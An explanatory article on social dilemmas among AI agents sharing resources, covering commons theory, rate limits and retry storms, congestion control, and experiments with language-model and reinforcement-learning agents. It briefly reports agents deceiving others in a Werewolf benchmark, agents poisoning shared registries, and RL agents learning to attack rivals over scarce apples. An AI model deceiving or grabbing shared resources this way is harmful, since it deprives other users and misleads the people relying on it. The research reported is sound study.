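# Cooperation and defection among AI agents that share a resource

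## What makes a shared resource a dilemma for the agents that use it?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by choosing actions, observing the results and choosing again. Most of the agents that organisations now deploy run on large language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how these agents repeatedly plan, act and observe. Agents are independent when each chooses its own actions without a common controller. Several independent agents may draw on one limited supply, such as the requests that a web service will accept, a computing budget or the fish in a simulated lake. What each agent takes affects what the others can get. Economists, political scientists and psychologists studied this situation among fishers, herders and farmers long before AI researchers did, and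 they supplied most of the vocabulary.

### Common-pool resources and public goods

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep users out of, and where each unit that one user takes is lost to the others. Fisheries, groundwater basins and pastures are the usual examples. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) applies the definition to learning agents and includes technological examples such as irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit.

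It is hard to exclude anyone from using a public good, but one user doesn't reduce what is available to others. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) gives the examples of national defence and a radio signal, which stays just as available to other listeners when one more tunes in.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes public goods dilemmas from commons dilemmas in multi-agent learning research. In a public goods dilemma, some agent has to give up something of its own to provide what everyone enjoys, and each would like the others to do it. In a commons dilemma, the resource already exists and the agents use it up. Free-riding, or benefiting from the restraint or work of others without contributing, occurs in both. A single resource can pose both problems, since farmers who share an irrigation canal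 must divide the water and clear the silt. Perolat and colleagues distinguish the two as appropriation (dividing the flow) and provision (maintaining the stock).

### The payoff conditions

Scarcity alone does not make a dilemma. The psychologist Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gave two conditions. Each individual receives a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, no matter what the others do, yet everyone receives less if all defect than if all cooperate. Defection here means taking more, or contributing less, than the group's rule or common interest requires, for one's own gain. For *n* agents, let D(*k*) and C(*k*) be the payoffs to an agent that defects or cooperates while *k* of the others cooperate. The conditions are then

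D(*k*) > C(*k*) for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, and C(*n* − 1) > D(0).

Both inequalities compare payoffs to the same agent, so the definition never requires weighing one party's gain against another's loss.

AI researchers often start with two players and use a looser definition. Four letters stand for the payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls T > R greed and P > S fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. Defecting in a Stag Hunt never earns an agent more than mutual cooperation would, so the game fails Dawes's first condition, but an agent that distrusts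 its partner may still defect.

Real resources change over time, and agents usually harvest them more than once. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore defines a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation and defection are policies, meaning rules for acting in every situation. The rewards that these policies earn must satisfy the inequalities.

### A renewable stock and five agents

Suppose five agents harvest from a stock of 100 units, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a cap of 100. (GovSim, a simulated commons for language-model agents, uses similar numbers.) If each agent takes 10, the 50 units left grow back to 100, and the agents can repeat this indefinitely. The sustainable take is the largest total they can remove each round without the stock shrinking over time, which here is 50. Any larger total is overuse, whatever the reason for it.

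If one agent takes 20 while the others keep to 10, the group removes 60, and the remaining 40 units grow to only 80. To bring the stock back to 100, the agents must leave 50 units, so they can take only 30 in the second round instead of 50. If they share that cut equally, each takes 6.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total | Against taking 10 twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that took 20 | 20 | 6 | 26 | +6 |
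| Each of the other four | 10 | 6 | 16 | −4 |
| The whole group | 60 | 30 | 90 | −10 |

The same result holds for each extra unit taken. The taker gains 1 unit, but the group loses 2 in the next round, because that unit would have doubled. If *n* users share the loss equally, the taker loses only 2/*n* units, so it gains overall when there are three or more users. With two users, it breaks even. A lone user has a net loss of one unit for every extra unit it takes, so it does better to hold back. Perolat and colleagues state the general rule that agents keep taking more as long as their own gain exceeds their share of the added loss to the group. In their simulation of apples that regrow near other apples, a lone agent learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably.

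A second agent that takes 20 also comes out 6 ahead of where restraint would have left it. If all five take 20, however, the stock is gone after one round. Each agent then has 20 units and gets no more, whereas restraint would have given it the same total after two rounds and more from the third. If the other four agents have each taken 20, the fifth decides whether anything remains to regrow. Leaving 10 units is worthwhile if the others will then let the stock recover, but not if they will take whatever grows back. So the first of Dawes's conditions holds over most of this example, but near exhaustion the better choice depends on whether the agent can trust the others.

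### When restraint is rational

An agent that values next round's units as highly as today's still gains by taking 20, because the +6 already includes its loss in the second round. The dilemma therefore doesn't depend on short-sightedness. Concern for the future changes the agent's best choice only when the other agents respond to what it did.

Suppose the other four agents can make the deviator sit out two rounds. In the first, they take 7.5 units each, which lets the stock recover. In the second, they divide the full 50 and take 12.5 each. Over three rounds each of them receives 30 units, the same as under universal restraint. The deviator receives 20 instead of 30, so the group's entire loss falls on it. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a unit that arrives next round. Taking 20 gains the deviator 10 units now and loses it 10 in each of the next two rounds, so restraint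 is the better choice when δ + δ² > 1, which means δ above about 0.62.

Shutting out a user is just what a common-pool resource makes difficult. A cruder threat needs no exclusion: after any breach, everyone takes as much as possible. If no agent can take more than 20 in a round, the deviator gets 20, then an equal share (16) of the 80 units that have grown back, and then nothing. Restraint is worth 10 per round for good, and it pays when

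10/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 16δ,

which holds for δ above about 0.68. The threat is believable, because an agent gains nothing by sparing a stock that four others are about to empty. It is also ruinous if anyone triggers it by mistake.

Both arguments assume that the other agents notice when one takes too much. If the stock is 40 when it should be 50, they can tell that too much was taken but not who took it, and they may punish an agent that showed restraint. The agents must also expect to meet again. If they all know which round is the last, nothing deters any of them from stripping the stock in that round. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end avoids this problem, and δ then also reflects the chance that another round takes place.

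Dawes pointed out that altruism, social norms and conscience lead many people to accept the smaller payoff. Based on the experiments available at the time, he hypothesized that people cooperate when they understand the dilemma and have some reason to believe that others will not defect. Experiments are needed to find out whether either factor works the same way for a trained program.

### Gordon, Hardin and Ostrom on overuse

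The modern economic theory of the commons began with fisheries. The Canadian economist Scott Gordon surveyed those of Prince Edward Island in 1951 and found that the numbers of fishermen and traps had risen substantially while landings had not. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) attributed what people called depletion or overexploitation to the sea's failure to yield economic rent, the surplus of the catch's value over the cost of landing it. A newcomer joins as long as the average boat earns more than a boat costs, ignoring the fall in everyone else's catch.

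In an invented example, each of *E* boats lands fish worth 10 − *E* and costs 2 to run. Four boats land fish worth 24 in total and spend 8, leaving a profit of 16. Each boat makes 4, so more boats join until there are eight. The total catch is then worth only 16, which just covers the costs. This can happen without the fish stock collapsing, and no fisher can prevent it alone because, as Karpoff notes, a single fisher can cut back but cannot keep others from entering.

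The ecologist Hardin (1968) gave the problem its familiar name in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, using the example of herdsmen who share a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives the full proceeds, nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in harm from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Dawes corrected this arithmetic by pointing out that there is no dilemma unless the total harm exceeds the gain. In his example, ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each graze a common, and adding an eleventh reduces every bull to 900 pounds. The herdsman who added it now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the herd as a whole has lost 100 pounds.

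In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, the central passage of his article, Hardin credited the idea to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Gordon and Anthony Scott usually get the credit for first stating the conventional theory, and that Hardin does not mention them. Hardin proposed private property where someone can fence the resource and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" where no one can. Karpoff argues that Hardin misidentified the cause as individual freedom and growing demand in a limited world, when it is use rights that exclude nobody. According to Karpoff, two competing users are enough to waste part of a fishery's value, however small the population.

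Other critics questioned whether shared ownership was to blame. The economists Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop argued in 1975 that common-property institutions had helped manage natural resources since prehistory, and that economists had confused them with unrestricted access. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom assembled evidence of such institutions. Her colleague Edella Schlager examined 44 groups of inshore fishers, none under government management, and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Shui Yan Tang rated 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems as performing well, a larger share than among government-run systems. These cases refute the claim that users of a commons are always trapped, but they do not establish how often users escape, because the researchers could include only cases that earlier scholars had recorded in enough detail.

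In Ostrom's laboratory experiments with Roy Gardner and James Walker, restraint did not come by itself. Eight people divided tokens between an option with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return fell with heavy use. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Game theory predicted that they would put in 64, and people who could not communicate put in even more. Overuse fell when the experimenters let participants talk, even though nothing they said was binding. Ostrom thus disputed how widely the theory applied. It described isolated strangers well, but it was rather poor at describing neighbours who can meet, watch one another and change the rules. She called the common features of such neighbours' arrangements design principles. Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, conceded much of this, writing that his most serious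 mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

### Conventions, norms and sanctions

A convention is a shared way of doing things that each agent follows because the others do, like driving on one side of the road. Once it exists, no agent gains by being the only one to break it. A norm is a shared expectation about what agents ought to do. An agent that breaks a norm meets disapproval or a sanction, which is a penalty for breaking a norm or rule.

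In the five-agent example, a convention could settle who harvests first, but it could not by itself hold each agent to 10 units, because an agent that takes 20 ends up 6 units ahead. A sanction worth more than 6 units removes that gain, and if the group catches only half of all breaches, the sanction must exceed 12. Each breach leaves the group 10 units worse off, so enforcement that uses more than 10 units to prevent each breach does more harm than the breaches would. Dawes gave the same warning about rewards and coercion in general.

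Agents can settle on a bad convention. Reid and colleagues list the lock-in of informal patterns among the risks of open networks of agents, because a pattern that enough agents follow is hard to change and can outlast the agents that started it.

### Overuse without defection

A harvest of 60 units from the stock of 100 can have several causes. One agent may defect, taking 20 because it gains by doing so, even though it knows that its share is 10. Or all five may miscalculate. If they aim at the sustainable take but wrongly believe that the stock multiplies by 2.5, they will conclude that leaving 40 units is enough, and take 12 each. Or the agents may fail to coordinate. They may know the growth rate and follow a rota in which one agent takes 18 and the other four take 8 each, a total of 50. If two agents each think it is their turn to take 18, the total is again 60.

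Defection, a wrong estimate of the growth rate, and confusion over a rota all leave 40 units, so an observer who sees only the stock can't tell which one occurred. Each needs a different remedy. A sanction deters a defector but doesn't help agents that have the growth rate wrong, which need better information. Agents confused about the rota need a signal that tells each one whose turn it is. Overuse out of fear, as in the Stag Hunt, is hard to classify as either defection or failed coordination, because the agent would rather cooperate and lacks only assurance that the others will.

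Agents, like observers, struggle to tell miscoordination from hostile behaviour. Reid and colleagues argue that agents lose the ability to do so in open environments, where nobody vouches for a stranger. Their evidence is indirect and includes a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games.

### What AI agents share today

AI agents already share request quotas, processor time, budgets and server capacity. Reid and colleagues describe a common case, a community-maintained server that offers tools such as a market data feed or a translation service. Its operator does not know which agents will connect, and the agents have no relationship except that they all rely on the server. Agents in open networks also share tool registries and reputation systems. These are closer to public goods, because one agent can read an entry without using it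 up for others. Agents can still spoil them by adding false or malicious content, which resembles Hardin's discussion of pollution, where the harm comes from what users put into a commons.

Digital resources differ from a fishery in two ways that affect the dilemma. First, an operator can often choose who has access, since issuing access keys is far easier than fencing the sea. Among agents that share a key, however, one can use most of the allowance unless someone has also set individual limits. Second, digital resources renew differently. Fish regrow in proportion to what the fishers leave, so overuse today shrinks tomorrow's supply. A quota that resets every minute returns in full however much the agents used, while a spent money budget does not return until someone, usually the principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for), pays again.

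## What happens when agents compete for a rate limit?

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given period. Every step taken by an agent that runs on a commercial language model counts toward such a cap, because it sends at least one request to the model's provider. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Rate limits*, the caps apply to a whole organisation and cover requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, where a token is a short piece of text. Ten agents working for one organisation therefore share one allowance, unless someone has divided it.

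### How a rate limit works

Anthropic enforces its caps with a token bucket. The tokens here are permits, not pieces of text. The bucket holds at most *B* permits and gains *r* permits per second. Each accepted request uses one permit, and the service refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. If the bucket holds *b* permits now and no requests arrive, it will hold min(*B*, *b* + *rt*) after *t* seconds.

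The size of the bucket determines how large a burst the service accepts. A limit of 60 requests per minute adds one permit per second. If the bucket holds a full 60 permits, the service can accept ten requests in the same second. If the bucket has room for only one permit, the service accepts one request and refuses nine, even if the agents send nothing else for the rest of the minute. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns developers about this case. Anthropic also has a ramp limit, which refuses requests when an organisation's use rises too quickly, even if the total is under the cap.

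A refused request returns error code 429, often with a number of seconds to wait. The program that sent it can give up, retry at once, or wait. Most guidance recommends exponential backoff, which means doubling the wait after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, up to some maximum. But if ten agents fail together and follow the same schedule, they all retry at the same moment. Careful programmers therefore add jitter, a random extra delay that differs between clients.

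### How retries multiply load

The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries do little harm when failures are rare and random, but when overload causes the failures, retries make it worse.

*ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of systems that switch between model providers, describes 100 parallel tasks that all fall back on a provider with a limit of 15 requests per minute. Each refused task waits exactly two seconds and tries again. Suppose the provider accepts 15 requests at once and then one every four seconds, and does not count refused requests against the limit. The last task gets through after 340 seconds, by which time the tasks have sent 7,410 requests to obtain 100 answers. With perfect scheduling, the tasks would have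 taken just as long but sent only 100 requests. Any task that stops after a fixed number of retries fails needlessly. *ContinuityBench* describes a worse outcome, in which the limit never recovers, but this can happen only if the provider counts refused requests against the limit or is overloaded by them.

Retries also multiply from one layer of software to the next. If a request fails with probability *p* and the client retries up to *n* times, it makes 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ attempts on average. With *p* = 0.5 and three retries, that comes to 1.875 (Mehan and Saluja, 2026, *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*). If an agent calls a tool, which calls a service, which calls a database, and the agent, tool and service all retry this way, the load on the database can rise to 1.875³, or about 6.6 times normal. In a more extreme example from Amazon's article, five layers that each try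 three times multiply the load on a failing database by 3⁵ = 243.

These figures are upper bounds. In a simulation, Mehan and Saluja made 60% of requests fail at three of five linked services. Standard retries, with backoff and jitter, raised the peak load by only 34% because full queues turned requests away. The formula had predicted a tenfold rise. Retries still cut the share of successful requests from 55.4% to 41.5%. Mehan and Saluja also searched 200 popular Python projects and found that only one of 113 retry configurations randomised its delay. Their search missed many projects' retry code, so the figure describes the configurations they could detect rather than common practice.

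Once retries have overloaded a service, the overload can persist after the original fault has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls this kind of breakdown a metastable failure. In an example from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a system that normally handles 300 requests per second slows down, and clients that stop waiting send 280 retries per second on top of 280 new requests. The system now faces 560 requests per second and can't recover by itself. The same paper reports that retries sustained more than half of 22 such failures that researchers had studied at 11 organisations.

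### A quota, a credit pool and a regrowing stock

Whether a shared limit creates a social dilemma depends on what happens to the units that nobody uses.

| | Per-minute quota | Prepaid credit pool | Regrowing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused units | Expire | Remain for later | Remain and multiply |
| Supply after heavy use | Returns within a minute | Stays empty until a reset or a new payment | Shrinks, perhaps for good |
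| What restraint achieves | Frees a place for another agent now | Saves units for more valuable work | Enlarges the total supply |
| Main problem | Who goes when | A race to spend | Overharvesting |

If a service accepts the first *C* requests each minute and refuses the rest, *C* requests succeed no matter how many agents ask. An agent that asks more often takes places from the others, but the group's total stays the same. The limit alone therefore makes agents compete over shares, which does not meet Dawes's second condition, that everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The group loses only if trivial requests displace urgent ones, or if the requests themselves do damage, for example by slowing the server or making agents abandon half-finished work.

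A credit pool can produce a full social dilemma even though the credits don't regrow. Suppose five agents share 100 API credits for a month. During the month, each will receive enough important jobs to use its share of 20 credits, and these jobs earn 3 points per credit. Each could also spend credits today on trivial jobs that earn 1 point per credit. If all five wait, each earns 60 points. If one agent spends 20 credits today and the five then divide the other 80 equally, that agent earns 68 points and the others earn 48 each. An agent gains 8 points by spending early, whatever the others do, but if all five spend early, each earns only 20. Early spending benefits an agent whenever important jobs earn less than *n* times as much per credit as trivial ones, where *n* is the number of agents, so the incentive to spend early grows with the size of the group.

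Anthropic's monthly spending cap works much like such a pool. The cap is $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for the standard tiers, and an organisation that reaches it loses access until the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. The service then returns the same 429 code as for an ordinary rate limit, but gives no waiting time. An agent that mistakes the cap for a rate limit may keep retrying for days, although no retry can succeed.

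### El Farol and the minority game

Many services slow down or fail for everyone when overloaded, rather than just rejecting the excess requests. Agents then face a congestion game, in which the value of access depends on how many others seek it. The best-known example comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who in 1994 used the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. An evening there is pleasant if the bar is not too full, and everyone must decide independently whether to go. If everyone expects an empty bar, they all go, so a forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong. Unlike in the dilemma of the commons, taking more is not always the better choice. As in the game of Chicken, an agent does better by doing the opposite of what the others do.

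The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the minority game in 1997. Players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) recounts that simple adaptive players kept attendance near capacity when their strategies were diverse, while human players swung between extremes.

As a benchmark for random choice, suppose ten agents share a service that can handle five requests per round, and each agent independently makes a request with probability one half. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations. Six or more agents make requests in 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 386 of them, so the service is overloaded in about 38% of rounds. Demand is below capacity in another 386 combinations and equals it in the remaining 252. If an overloaded service fails every request, an average of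 2.5 agents are served per round. If it accepts the first five requests and refuses the rest, the average is about 4.4. If all ten agents always make requests, these averages become zero and five.

Independence matters as well as the average. If each of *N* agents asks with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

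For the ten agents above, the variance is 2.5 if they choose independently and 7 if ρ is 0.2. Agents built on the same model may well reason alike, which hurts them only when they need to choose differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes a game that rewards matching choices. Two copies of a model, unable to communicate, pick the same option and earn 3 and 2 points, whereas players who randomised according to the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium would average 1.2 each.

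### Congestion control on the internet

Network engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, by Jacobson, reports that in October 1986 the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A November 1988 version of the paper, by Jacobson and Karels, traced much of the internet's congestion to the software that computers used to send data. When written in the obvious way, that software responded to a crowded network in exactly the wrong way.

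Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks*, described how throughput rises with a network's load up to a "knee", levels off, and then collapses at a "cliff". Senders should stay near the knee, but they have no information about how many others there are. Chiu and Jain showed that senders converge to an efficient and equal division from any starting point if each raises its rate by a fixed amount while the network is clear and cuts it by a fixed proportion when the network signals congestion.

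Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 100 and start at rates of 80 and 10. Both add one unit at a time until they reach 86 and 16, which together exceed the capacity, and then both halve their rates to 43 and 8. The additions left the gap between them at 70, and the halving reduced it to 35. Each further cycle halves the gap again, so the senders approach equal shares without exchanging a message.

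A sender that ignores the rule gains at the expense of those that obey it. Park gives an example with two senders in *Congestion Control*, a set of university lecture notes. If both hold back, each transmits 5 megabits per second. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 9. If neither does, each gets 3. The payoffs are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though a single greedy sender leaves the total at 10 and only takes bandwidth from the other. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues noted the conventional belief that the network's stability depended on "socially responsible" congestion control, and used a game-theoretic model to examine whether selfish senders would endanger it.

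Programmers built restraint into the software that sends data over the internet, so users did not have to choose it each time. Client software for cloud services does the same. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the standard mode of Amazon's client software uses exponential backoff with jitter and a quota on retries by default. An agent that calls a service through such software has these limits whatever its model would have decided, but an agent that writes its own retry loop doesn't get them automatically.

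### Experiments with language-model agents

Mori and Johnson tested how language models behave when they decide for themselves whether to ask for a limited resource. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds with a total of 154 agents, three or four per experiment, and a capacity of one or two. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, and saw how many agents had asked over the last five to ten rounds, but could not communicate. An agent scored +1 for asking when there was room or staying away when there was overload, and −1 otherwise. Each agent had one of six personalities, such as cautious, optimistic or neutral.

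If each of four agents asks at random with probability one half and the capacity is two, overload occurs in 31.25% of rounds. With smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku), it occurred in 53.8% of rounds, and with larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5), in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson argue that models that reason similarly find the same patterns in a short history and so make the same choice.

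The larger models asked too often, so acting in step cannot be the whole explanation for their overloads. Overload here means at least three requests, so overload in 72.5% of rounds implies an average of at least 2.2 requests per round, which is above capacity. Correlation spreads demand more widely around its average but does not raise the average. The scoring may have encouraged too many requests, because an agent lost as much by staying away when there was room as by making a request during an overload. If four selfish players randomise so that asking and staying away have the same expected score, each asks with probability of about 0.65 and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as these selfish players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

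Personality had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three larger-model agents with a capacity of one, overload was 25% when all were cautious, 70% when all were contrarian, 81% when all followed trends and 89% when all were optimistic, compared with a random benchmark of 25.9%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they did not match the runs with larger and smaller models for personality or added randomness. Their result that more capable agents fail more often is therefore tentative, and the models tested are no longer current.

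They also sorted the 154 agents into three behavioural types with a clustering algorithm:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they asked | Rounds in which they asked during overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% |

The aggressive agents used the resource most successfully. Conservative agents' longest stretch without it averaged 73.5 rounds, and three opportunistic agents asked in every round and never obtained it. Mori and Johnson call the types "tribes", but the agents did not know or contact one another, and the researchers set the number of clusters at three. The headline figure of 72.5% overload also fits poorly with the average for the aggressive type. In runs with that much overload, the average agent must have asked during overload in at least 54% of rounds, but 19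 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models fell into the aggressive type, which averaged only 20.6%.

Other versions of the game reward caution more. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent earns 10 points at an uncrowded bar, loses 2 at a crowded one, and always earns 1 for staying home. Overload rates from games with such different payoffs aren't comparable.

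### Agents that know neither the capacity nor their own number

In March 2026 Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, removed the information that the earlier agents had. Seven agents ran on small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. They knew neither the capacity nor how many agents there were. Each model received only a string of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicted the next one. Outside code that did know the capacity then added up the probabilities for every figure that would fit within it. If the result is *f*, the agent asked with probability

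*df* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*),

where *d* is the agent's disposition, from 1 for an agent that follows its forecast to 0 for one that does the opposite. The language models thus supplied forecasts, while a formula and a random draw made the decisions.

Johnson compared five increasingly sophisticated populations of agents. In the simplest, each agent flipped a coin independently. The others added learning, different models and finally a mechanism that grouped agents with similar dispositions. The coin-flipping agents caused the least overload when capacity was less than about half the number of agents. Above that level, mixed populations that learned brought overload close to zero. The crossover stayed near half the number of agents in populations of 11 and 15.

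The coin-flipping agents had an advantage, however, because their probability was set to capacity divided by the number of agents. Agents in the other populations had neither figure. Johnson's advice that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run "identical cheap firmware" holds only if someone programs the right probability into the firmware.

Another finding, that some agents do well while the system fails, depends on the scoring, which counts staying away from an overloaded resource as a win. With a capacity of one and the grouping mechanism in place, overload occurred in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. No agent can have obtained the resource in more than the 8.5% of rounds that had room, so the winners mostly predicted a crowd correctly and stayed away. The groups also did not arise by themselves, because Johnson programmed the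 rules by which agents joined and left them.

### From the experiments to real services

A commercial rate limit differs from these games in ways that mostly help the agents. It accepts requests up to its capacity instead of rejecting all of them when there are too many. A refused agent can try again seconds later, so a wrong guess usually causes a delay rather than a lost round. Anthropic's API responses also include how much of the allowance remains, although they can't include what other agents are about to do.

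The code around a model, rather than the model itself, often decides how to respond to a rate limit. In the negotiation experiment *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), this code handled rate-limit errors with up to ten retries and waits of 2 to 120 seconds. Over 3,800 rounds, only 20 decisions failed after all retries, all from one model that had sustained rate-limit errors. Agents that can communicate may still overuse a shared resource. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), as summarised by Mori and Johnson, 20 agents that could talk to one another formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity.

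The danger of identical timing does carry over. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started 11 coding agents at once on a single API key (*HiveMind*, 2026). Three failed partway through their work, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. The errors were two broken connections and one gateway failure, not 429s, so the agents collided over connections, and the incident does not prove that they had used up their quota. In tests on a simulated service with a rate limit, no agents failed in a group of five, while 73% to 100% failed in groups of ten or more. The simulated agents stopped at their first error, so these figures are a worst case for agents that back off and retry. When the researchers sent ten agents to model servers on their own machine, which queue requests instead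 of refusing them, all ten finished.

Those 11 agents worked for one user, who could have changed their timing. An operator whose customers share a quota has less control over demand. GitLab's *Elevated count of Claude Opus 4.6 rate limit exceeded errors* (2026) describes such a case. GitLab, a software development platform, gives its customers access to Claude models through a single Anthropic quota that they all share. On 31 March 2026, many customers' requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 began to fail. One external IP address, using automated trial accounts, had sent over 68% of the requests to one of GitLab's AI endpoints and exhausted the quota.

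GitLab had no combined count of usage across its two AI services, and missing settings for the two models left some of their usage untracked. It advised customers to switch temporarily to another model and blocked the address. The block stopped over 15,000 events, but unusual traffic from other addresses continued. The abuse came from an outside user, and GitLab's report gives no sign that its customers' agents had developed a norm of overuse. The incident does show that a shared quota gives ordinary users little protection when a newcomer can easily open accounts and no individual limit stops those accounts from taking most of the supply.

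## What do reinforcement-learning agents learn to do with a shared resource?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them and gradually shifts towards those that earn more. Nobody tells it that a resource is shared or that it should hold back, so researchers have used such programs to see how much restraint trial and error produces by itself. Most of this work uses simple video games in which agents move around a grid and collect apples from a stock that, unlike a rate limit, can run out for good.

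### Markov games and independent learning

The standard description of such a setting is a Markov game. It has a set of states, which in an apple game are the possible positions of agents and apples. At each step every agent observes part of the current state and picks an action. The state and the combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Agent *i* tries to maximise its expected total reward,

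*V*ᵢ = E[*r*ᵢ,₀ + δ*r*ᵢ,₁ + δ²*r*ᵢ,₂ + …],

where *r*ᵢ,ₜ is its reward at step *t* and δ is again the present value of a unit that arrives one step later.

In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. A common choice is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*o*, *a*) of the total reward that follows if it takes action *a* after observation *o*. When it receives a reward *r* and a new observation *o*′, it moves the estimate a little towards *r* + δ max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′), the reward plus the discounted value of its best next action. A deep Q-network (DQN) holds these estimates in a neural network and learns from a stored batch of past experience.

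Q-learning works best when the consequences of an action don't change over time. When several agents learn together, the consequences do change, because each agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) deliberately accepted this limitation in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* because they wanted to describe how simple learners affect one another, not to design better ones.

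### Why independent learners overuse a resource

The regrowth rates in the apple game Harvest show how weak the incentive to hold back can be. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set the chance that an apple regrows in an empty cell at 0.05 per step if three or more apples lie within two cells of it. The chance is 0.02 with two apples nearby, 0.005 with one, and zero with none.

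Suppose an agent eats one of three apples near an empty cell. It gains 1 immediately, but the average wait for a new apple in that cell rises from 20 steps to 50. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, the present value of that next apple falls by 0.17, from 0.83 to 0.66. If five agents are equally likely to pick it, the eater's share of the loss is about 0.03. On this rough count, which includes only the next apple from each cell, a lone agent should leave an apple if eating it would slow regrowth in at least six empty cells. An agent in a group of five would have to slow regrowth in 30 cells before its loss matched its gain, but only 12 cells lie within range of any apple.

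The agents do not know these figures and must learn them from experience. The reward for eating an apple arrives in the same step, but the loss comes dozens of steps later, mixed with the effects of everything the other agents did in the meantime. The other agents also keep changing their behaviour, which makes learning harder. If an agent happens to leave an apple and a rival eats it, the agent learns that leaving apples earns nothing. This is correct as long as the rivals are greedy, and the rivals learn the same thing when the agent eats apples they leave.

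### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma and an empirical test for it. They train agents under different conditions and classify the resulting policies as cooperative or defecting by a measured behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. They then play the policies against each other in pairs. The average total rewards are the payoffs R, P, S and T, and the game counts as a sequential social dilemma if these satisfy the standard social-dilemma inequalities.

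In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples that are worth 1 each and grow back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits put its rival in a temporary time-out. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long time-outs lasted, and trained DQN agents for 40 million steps in each setting. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and much less when apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. Most of the settings that met the inequalities defining a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

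In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents eat, so the agents cannot overuse them. This makes the apples more like a per-minute quota than a fishery. The experiment is evidence that agents can learn to fight over shares of a scarce resource, but not that they will exhaust a stock.

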